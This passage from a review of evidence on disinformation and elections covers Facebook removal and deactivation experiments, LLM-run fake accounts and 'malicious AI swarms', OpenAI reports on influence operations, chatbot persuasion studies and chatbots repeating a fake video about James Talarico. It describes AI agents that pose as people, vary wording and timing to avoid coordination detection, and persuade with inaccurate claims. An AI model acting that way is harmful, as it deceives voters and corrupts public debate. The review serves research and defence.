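Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, in the article for UTS that gave the exposure figures, calls the study good science but thinks that people will draw the wrong conclusions from it. His most serious objection is that any false content the software missed stayed in both groups' feeds. The software matched the fact-checkers' few verdicts to other posts, labelling about 180 million pieces of content in 2020. Rizoiu adds that state-backed operations rotate their accounts to stay below thresholds like the one for repeat offenders. An operator who abandons an account after one strike would never have reached it. The experiment therefore tests the removal of known, persistent sources, and could easily miss the fake accounts that worry people most.

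He also points out that Meta's emergency measures made the control group's feeds cleaner than usual. But if those measures cut untrustworthy content by 24 percent, the difference is small. Without them, the experiment would have removed about four untrustworthy posts a day from a Facebook user's feed instead of three.

The experiment removed only about three of the roughly 250 posts a participant saw each day, or some 270 posts over 91 days. On Instagram, it removed about 12 of 1,050 posts a day, or about 1,100 in total. Rizoiu compares this with attitudes that people have built up over decades. The objection is a fair reason not to expect much, but it also supports the researchers' practical conclusion. If untrustworthy sources make up only a little of what people see, a platform that removes them can't change much more for a typical user than this experiment did.

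The participants volunteered, and people who agree to let a company alter their feed may be unusual. If they are more interested in politics, their opinions may be firmer than other people's. Someone who believes Meta is part of a conspiracy would probably refuse to join, so the study would miss some of the people with the most extreme beliefs.

Meta's role is harder to assess. Twelve of the 30 authors work or used to work for the company, which supplied the software, the fact-checking labels and the data, and paid for recruitment and data collection. The academics had the same safeguards as in the study of deceptive networks. The lead academics also took no money from Meta, and the company could reject proposed designs only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's appointed observer, nevertheless concluded that Meta had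 set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Wagner also called the studies rigorous, carefully checked and transparent. So the published results are probably reliable, but outsiders can't know what the academics would have studied if they had run the project themselves.

Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist quoted by Scimex, worried about how Meta would present the results. When the companion studies came out in 2023, Meta's president of global affairs said there was little evidence that social media causes harmful polarization. The researchers had claimed only that changing the feed for a few months was unlikely to change attitudes.

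Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also say that removing untrustworthy sources is unlikely to have immediate effects on beliefs, which leaves open the possibility of later effects. They add that their findings give limited guidance on what happens when a platform stops fact-checking. Without the American fact-checking programme that produced the strikes, Meta could no longer carry out this intervention in the United States. Rizoiu reports that in March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board judged the programme's replacement, in which users write notes on misleading posts, an inadequate substitute.

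### Paying people to leave Facebook or Instagram

Experiments can change what people see even more by having them leave the platform altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27 percent to stay off it for the six weeks before the vote. The others received $25 to stay off for the first week only, so that everyone deactivated an account. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

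Not everyone kept to the agreement. On a given day, 15 to 20 percent of the people in the six-week group still used the platform, compared with about 90 percent of the others. The researchers scaled up the differences between the groups to allow for this. These are the 95 percent intervals for four of their main outcomes, the first three in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook | Effect of leaving Instagram |
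|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge | −0.069 to 0.003 | −0.028 to 0.050 |
| Preferring one's own party's people to the other's | −0.062 to 0.000 | −0.064 to 0.003 |
| Favourable view of Trump | −0.030 to 0.005 | −0.014 to 0.021 |
| Vote, from −1 (Biden) to 1 (Trump) | −0.046 to −0.005 | −0.012 to 0.034 |

The figure for knowledge combines two opposite results. People who left Facebook became worse at recognizing real news events, by 0.098 standard deviations, nearly a fifth of the gap between participants with and without a college degree. But they became slightly better at telling true claims from false ones that were circulating, by 0.042 standard deviations. In particular, they were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast and that a laptop proved Joe Biden had taken bribes.

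The improvement was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, but it is still the closest these experiments come to evidence that using Facebook makes people believe more falsehoods. It doesn't contradict the removal experiment, because leaving Facebook also cuts out false claims from friends, politicians and sources that no fact-checker had caught. The removal experiment could also have failed to detect an effect as small as 0.042.

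The estimate for votes attracted more attention. People who left Facebook moved 0.026 points away from Trump on a scale where switching from Trump to Biden counts as two points, which is equivalent to 13 in every 1,000 participants switching. Allcott and colleagues say that an effect this large would matter in a close election, but it just missed the significance threshold they had set in advance. People's opinions of Trump also barely changed, and given the usual link between opinion and vote, we would expect a shift of only about 0.008. The true effect may well be smaller than 0.026, and it would include the effect of everything on Facebook, from campaign advertising to posts by relatives.

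Turnout did not change measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Leaving either platform did reduce political participation, mostly posting about politics and signing petitions online. Undecided voters, whom fake stories would be most likely to persuade, responded much like everyone else.

Allcott and colleagues warn against applying the results to people who would not leave for $150, or to much longer absences. Facebook invited 10.6 million people, and fewer than 20,000 ended up in the main analysis. Most outcomes rely on survey answers. If everyone left Facebook at once, news organizations and campaigns would also behave differently, which an experiment on individuals can't detect. In a related experiment, removing only political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout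 (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*).

### Why repetition works in the laboratory but removal changes little

In the laboratory, seeing a claim one more time makes it seem truer, but removing hundreds of posts from a feed had no measurable effect. These results are mostly consistent when the two kinds of experiment are put on the same scale.

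Laboratory participants have usually encountered a claim only once before, from the experimenter. During an election, people also hear prominent claims from television, friends and the candidates themselves. Suppose someone encounters the claim that the election was fraudulent 23 times, including three times in Facebook posts from repeat offenders. Removing those posts leaves 20 encounters. If the effect of repetition is logarithmic, as Hassan and Barber found, going from 20 encounters to 23 adds about a fifth as much as going from one to two. For headlines, the second encounter adds about 0.17 standard deviations, so the three posts add about 0.03. If only one participant in five had such posts in their feed, the average effect across the experiment would be about 0.007, far below 0.06, the smallest effect it could reliably detect.

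The numbers of encounters are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. The laboratory result and the null result could both be correct, and a feed full of repeated falsehoods could make many individual claims seem slightly truer without any experiment of this size detecting the effect. The calculation would come out differently for a claim that people saw nowhere else, because the first few encounters matter most. A false story about an obscure local candidate is more likely to be such a claim than one about a president.

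The outcomes also differ. Laboratory participants rate statements, such as trivia, about which they have no prior opinion. The removal experiment measured belief in particular false claims, but also trust in the media and hostility to the other party, which nobody expects to change because a headline has become familiar. Magdalena Wojcieszak adds, in the University of Warsaw's article, that most people are not very interested in politics and take in little political information.

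Removing exposure also doesn't necessarily undo its effects. In Azzimonti and Fernandes's model, people keep the false evidence they have collected, so deleting the bots late in a campaign does almost nothing. An experiment on X suggests that something similar can happen to real users. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved to the ranked feed became more conservative on some political questions, but those who moved away from it showed no comparable shift in the other direction. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, cites this result as a contrast to the studies on Facebook. The experiment tested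 ranking, not false content, but it weakens the inference that something never had an effect because removing it changed nothing.

Clementson argues that ranking gives some messages a larger audience, and that posters learn from this and produce more of the same. An experiment that hides a publisher's posts from 8,000 volunteers does not affect the rest of its audience or its income. If a platform hid the same posts from everyone, a business like the Kosovo networks would lose the traffic it depends on and might quit or change what it posts. Experiments that compare individual users on the same platform cannot measure this effect, which would reach people through what others stop publishing.

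## Fake accounts run by language models

The experiments in the previous section changed which posts people saw. Besides posting, an account run by a language model can answer replies, keep a record of earlier conversations and change its approach when a message fails. Few fake accounts could do this in 2016 or 2020, when researchers collected most of the evidence on exposure and votes. The older models of opinion are still useful because their rules are explicit, so researchers can replace the rule that assumes a crude bot and work out how the predictions change.

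### What changes in the models

Azzimonti and Fernandes assumed that 85 percent of people recognize bots and ignore them. If accounts that can converse fool more people, false evidence enters the network in more places and spreads sooner.

Similarity matters most in Keijzer and Mäs's simulations, where people adopt beliefs only from those who already resemble them. A random contact agreed with their bot on an average of 0.67 of three questions, and so had a 22 percent chance of adopting its special claim after each message. If an account first learned a person's views and copied them on the other two questions, that chance would rise to 67 percent.

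Copying would also remove the weakness of very active bots. In the earlier example, A held (2, 1, 3) and the bot held (X, 1, 1). Constant messages made A so much like the bot that A had nothing left in common with a friend, B. If the bot presented itself to A as (X, 1, 3), it could persuade A only of X. However often the bot wrote, A would still agree with B on the third question and could pass the claim on to B. One public profile can't match everybody, so the operator would need many accounts or private conversations.

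Azzimonti and Fernandes also found that selective listening protected people, because their bots quickly became extreme and people with moderate views stopped listening to them. An adaptive bot could instead keep its opinions close to its target's. Suppose that a person at 0.3 gives a fifth of their attention to a bot that always posts an opinion 0.1 above theirs. Their opinion rises by 0.02 a round and reaches 0.7 after 20 rounds. But if they give another fifth to a truthful source at 0, they settle at 0.1, whereas a bot fixed at 1 would have held them at 0.5 if they had kept listening to it. By adapting, the bot keeps its audience but loses most of its influence over people who also listen to a truthful source.

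Language models also let each operator run more accounts. A paid writer who held 14-minute conversations one after another would finish about 34 in an eight-hour day, so talking to 160,000 voters would take some 4,700 working days. Software can hold thousands of conversations at once. The experiments in the previous section suggest that extra accounts are worth more than extra posts. Accounts that vary their wording and timing are also harder to detect by looking for coordination.

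### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that these abilities together produce a new kind of threat. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents (programs that plan and act on their own) that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt in real time to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

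Schroeder and colleagues contrast swarms of fake accounts run by language models with the Russian accounts of 2016, which had a narrow audience and no effect on opinions that Eady and colleagues could detect. Schroeder and colleagues think the Russian case shows how expensive and slow an operation is when people run it by hand. One person with a swarm could direct thousands of personas, find receptive communities, test many versions of a message and stay in a community for years. They don't claim that the Russian operation failed entirely, because it also aimed to spread distrust.

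The harm they stress most is false consensus. People judge a claim partly by what others seem to think, and a crowd's judgement is reliable only if its members judge independently. If 100 people each independently have a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 97 percent of the time. If fake accounts that all give the wrong answer replace 30 of these people, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, although the 70 real people judge as well as before. Someone who noticed that the 30 were copying each other could discount them, so the argument depends on the fake accounts sounding human and varied.

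Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, or fill the web with text that later language models are trained on. If users come to suspect that everyone is a bot, they may retreat into private groups or trust only celebrities and verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, since platforms lose money if people leave and so have a reason to intervene, and distrust may send some readers back to professional journalism. They recommend continuous monitoring for coordination with public audits, ways to prove that an account belongs to a person without revealing who it is, and action against companies that sell fake engagement. These measures are meant to make manipulation more expensive, because detection cannot be perfect.

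The article's weak point is its explanation of 2016. The people who saw most of the Russian posts were committed Republicans, and more labour would not by itself have put those posts in front of undecided voters. A swarm would have to get real people outside that group to follow it or talk to it. This is also the decisive step in Truong and colleagues' simulations, and the article gives no measurement of how well a swarm would manage it.

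### Swarms and people who use AI

A person who uses ChatGPT to write posts for 50 accounts isn't running a swarm. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, separate four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. Many accounts have distinct invented identities, but people still direct them.
3. Agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision.
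4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and share out the work among themselves.

They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and software to come first. In such teams, a local operator supplies credibility, knowledge of the place and access to accounts, while the software supplies volume. They focus on Africa, where models still perform much worse in many languages than in English. This hinders both attackers and the automated moderation that might catch them.

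An early case of the second level is fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described in 2023. The accounts used stolen pictures, replied to and retweeted one another, and promoted suspicious websites with text that ChatGPT had probably written. Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had posted the stock phrases chatbots use to decline requests. Software for detecting machine-written text could not tell the accounts from people. A more careful operator would have removed the phrases, so fox8 shows that such networks existed by 2023 but not how many there were.

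OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes reports on the operations it finds among its users. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that the people behind them typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write posts for invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and to help manage accounts on several platforms. They also used it to polish their work reports, a sign that people were still in charge. In August, OpenAI described a fake think tank with links to Russia that used ChatGPT mostly to write posts promoting its own articles.

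The most detailed cases are in OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented person. They recruited local staff, who apparently did not know whom they worked for and wrote much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) adds that they also used it to write reports to their superiors. Claims of success in such reports are weak evidence of influence, because the operators have reason to exaggerate.

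The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) gives the same number of articles. About a dozen outlets published or republished them. The operation's AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention, so its reach came from editors who accepted the articles rather than from fake users who persuaded people in conversation.

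All these operations belong to the first two levels. However, OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service, so an operator running a freely available model on private computers would not appear in its reports.

### How persuasive a conversation can be

Researchers have measured the effect of conversation with a chatbot far more precisely than the effect of fake accounts. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarizes experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran before three elections. Participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for a randomly chosen candidate, and then rated the candidates again.

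In a study of 2,306 participants about two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives different figures, almost 4 points for Harris voters and 2.3 for Trump voters. Waldron reports that the largest effect was roughly four times that of traditional advertisements from 2016 and 2020.

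Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Trump and Harris were unusually familiar candidates, which probably explains part of the gap between these results and the American ones. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. The American effects had weakened after a month but were still present. According to Science News, they seldom changed how people planned to vote, since a voter can warm to one candidate and still prefer the other.

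In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

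Using participants' personal details to tailor messages added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average, although many commentators had feared tailored messages most. Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence increased persuasion much more, but it also made the models less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 percent of the checkable claims were inaccurate, against 16 percent on average. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to invent information led it to make more of them without making it more persuasive.

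Another experiment compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They offered cash prizes of up to £1,000. Everyone argued by text for a given policy, with people who did not know them. These are the average shifts in opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

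| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It produced replies of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When it was slowed down and limited to shorter messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive.

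When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of the effect remained after one month. A campaign of conversations would therefore work best in the last weeks before a vote.

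### An agreed conversation and a post in a feed

These figures come from people who had signed up for a study, agreed to discuss politics and focused on the discussion for several minutes. In the Facebook study of deceptive networks, by contrast, a post counted as viewed after a quarter of a second.

The difference in attention probably matters more than whether people read a message or have a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, reading a 200-word message written by a model moved opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model added about 3 more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for either interactive or tailored messages over a generic one, although smaller studies can easily miss a three-point gap. If a short text moves people by 7 points in a survey, while television advertisements barely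 moved them in a field experiment, the survey setting must account for much of the effect.

A fake account also has to find people who will talk to it, which Rand calls a high bar. Suppose an operator's accounts write to 100,000 people and one in 100 talks for as long as the experiments' participants did. If those 1,000 people shift by 10 points, the average shift across all 100,000 is 0.1 points. If the effect fades as fast as it did in the experiments, about 0.04 points would remain a month later. The people who answer might also be those with the strongest views, who would be hardest to persuade.

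A third difference is what people know about the other party. Lin and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI, and the participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025). A social bot hides both facts. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories even when they took it for a human expert, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on respect for AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, however, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it politically biased. An account that passed for a like-minded neighbour would avoid that suspicion until someone exposed it.

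Fake accounts outside experiments could be more persuasive than those tested, because they could befriend someone for months before mentioning politics. The participants in the experiments met a stranger only once. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. None of these experiments tested an artificial friendship, which would be hard to do ethically.

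### Simulated users that are language models

Releasing a swarm on real voters would be unethical, so some researchers release one on simulated people. In the agent-based models of earlier sections, users followed a few fixed rules. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead give each simulated user an invented personality and use a language model to determine what the user posts, likes or shares. Language models also run the campaign's accounts, and a hidden manager model reviews their progress and sends them instructions. The campaign has ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results.

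The users' beliefs don't come from the language model's own reasoning, however. Each belief is a number from 0 to 10. When a user encounters a relevant post, a model acting as judge rates it, and the belief changes by

persuasiveness × trust in the source × the user's own weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

Direction is positive or negative, depending on which way the post pushes the belief. With invented values of 0.6, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.1, +1 and 0.8, one post raises the belief by 0.024. The repetition weight falls each time the user sees the same post, down to a set minimum, whereas every copy counts in full in Azzimonti and Fernandes's model.

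Olejnik and colleagues simulated 10,000 users with and without the campaign's 1,000 accounts, in 13 matched pairs of runs. The campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. These shifts are small, given that the campaign had one account for every ten users and about half the users had some contact with it. The researchers also ran a simulation with 100,000 users to show that the software could handle that many.

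The direction of these results follows almost directly from the formula, since any relevant post that the judge finds persuasive moves a belief toward the post's position. Their size depends on the chosen update rate. The formula also has no term for forgetting, although real people lost most of the effect of a conversation within months. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They have not calibrated the simulation against real people, and they recommend comparing the judge's ratings with human ones. They also warn that the results may depend on which language model plays the users.

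The simulation can still show where a campaign's posts travel, which accounts encounter the campaign and whether a detector would flag it. Schroeder and colleagues' study of Africa cites another simulation, by Orlando and colleagues (2026), among the evidence that language-model agents could coordinate invented personas and adapt to feedback. That simulation concerns cooperation among the agents and does not show whether a person would believe them.

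Researchers could use the persuasion experiments to test the simulated audience. They could give simulated British adults the same 200-word messages and conversations, then check whether their views shift by 7 and 10 points and whether most of the shift disappears within ten months. A simulation that failed this test would be a poor guide to a campaign, but even one that passed would still need checking against a real feed, where most people scroll past such messages.

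### A fake video that chatbots repeated

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a man claiming in a video to be a former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026) found that the video was fake, and the man whose identity it used said he was not in it. The analysis firm Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a group connected to Russia that had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

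According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. About eight million people voted in Texas in the 2022 midterms. At that turnout, even if all the viewers were Texan voters, a persuasion rate of 0.7 percent would switch about 6,000 votes and move the margin by 0.15 percentage points. A rate of 5 percent would move it by about one point. Many viewers must have lived elsewhere or already opposed Talarico, so the effect of the first day's views was probably well below either figure.

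The video's claim also spread through chatbots. Nearly a day after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. The AI summary above Google's search results did too, citing pages that didn't mention the matter. The chatbots had little reliable reporting to draw on yet. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, argues that a false claim gains authority when a chatbot gives it as an answer. She adds that Storm-1516 may have benefited without targeting chatbots.

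NewsGuard tested how chatbots answered but did not measure how many voters asked them such questions. Someone who asks whether a candidate has been accused has probably heard the rumour already, so the answer would more often confirm the claim than introduce it. Confirmation still matters, because the first few repetitions of a claim increase belief in it the most, and a source that seems independent should increase belief more than a repeated post.

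### Does the older evidence still apply?

One view is that studies of 2016 and 2020 are now a poor guide. They measured operations with limited staff, whose accounts could rarely sustain an argument and whose posts were a tiny part of what people saw. Language models remove the limit on staff and can argue better than professionals. Based on the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model is predicted to add 1.6 points of persuasion, and better training can add more. If this view is right, finding no effect from a few posts a week would be weak evidence about accounts that answer every reply.

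The other view is that attention has always been the main limit on these campaigns, and AI does little to change that. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results are the best evidence for AI's persuasive power, point out that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. The figures in the earlier sections support this. Rally Forge reached about 900 times as many Facebook users in 2020 as the Russian agency did, while the AI moved opinions only about three times as far as an ordinary person did. An operator would gain much more from having one person with a large audience reshare its posts than from better arguments. If every campaign uses the same tools, the extra messages will also compete for the same limited space in people's feeds.

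The second view fits the documented cases better so far. The Iranian articles and the Talarico video gained their audience through editors, a platform and chatbots, while the AI-written comments went largely unnoticed. But these are the operations that somebody caught, and an account working slowly in a small private group would leave much less evidence. The best test would be for platforms to report how many people reply to the fake accounts they remove, how long the exchanges last and whether those people had already made up their minds. Researchers could then multiply the measured rate of engagement by the effects from the persuasion experiments, instead of guessing that one person in 100 engages.

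The attention argument is weakest when people start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. An operator who gets a false claim into the chatbots' answers doesn't need to attract anyone's attention or create a convincing fake account.
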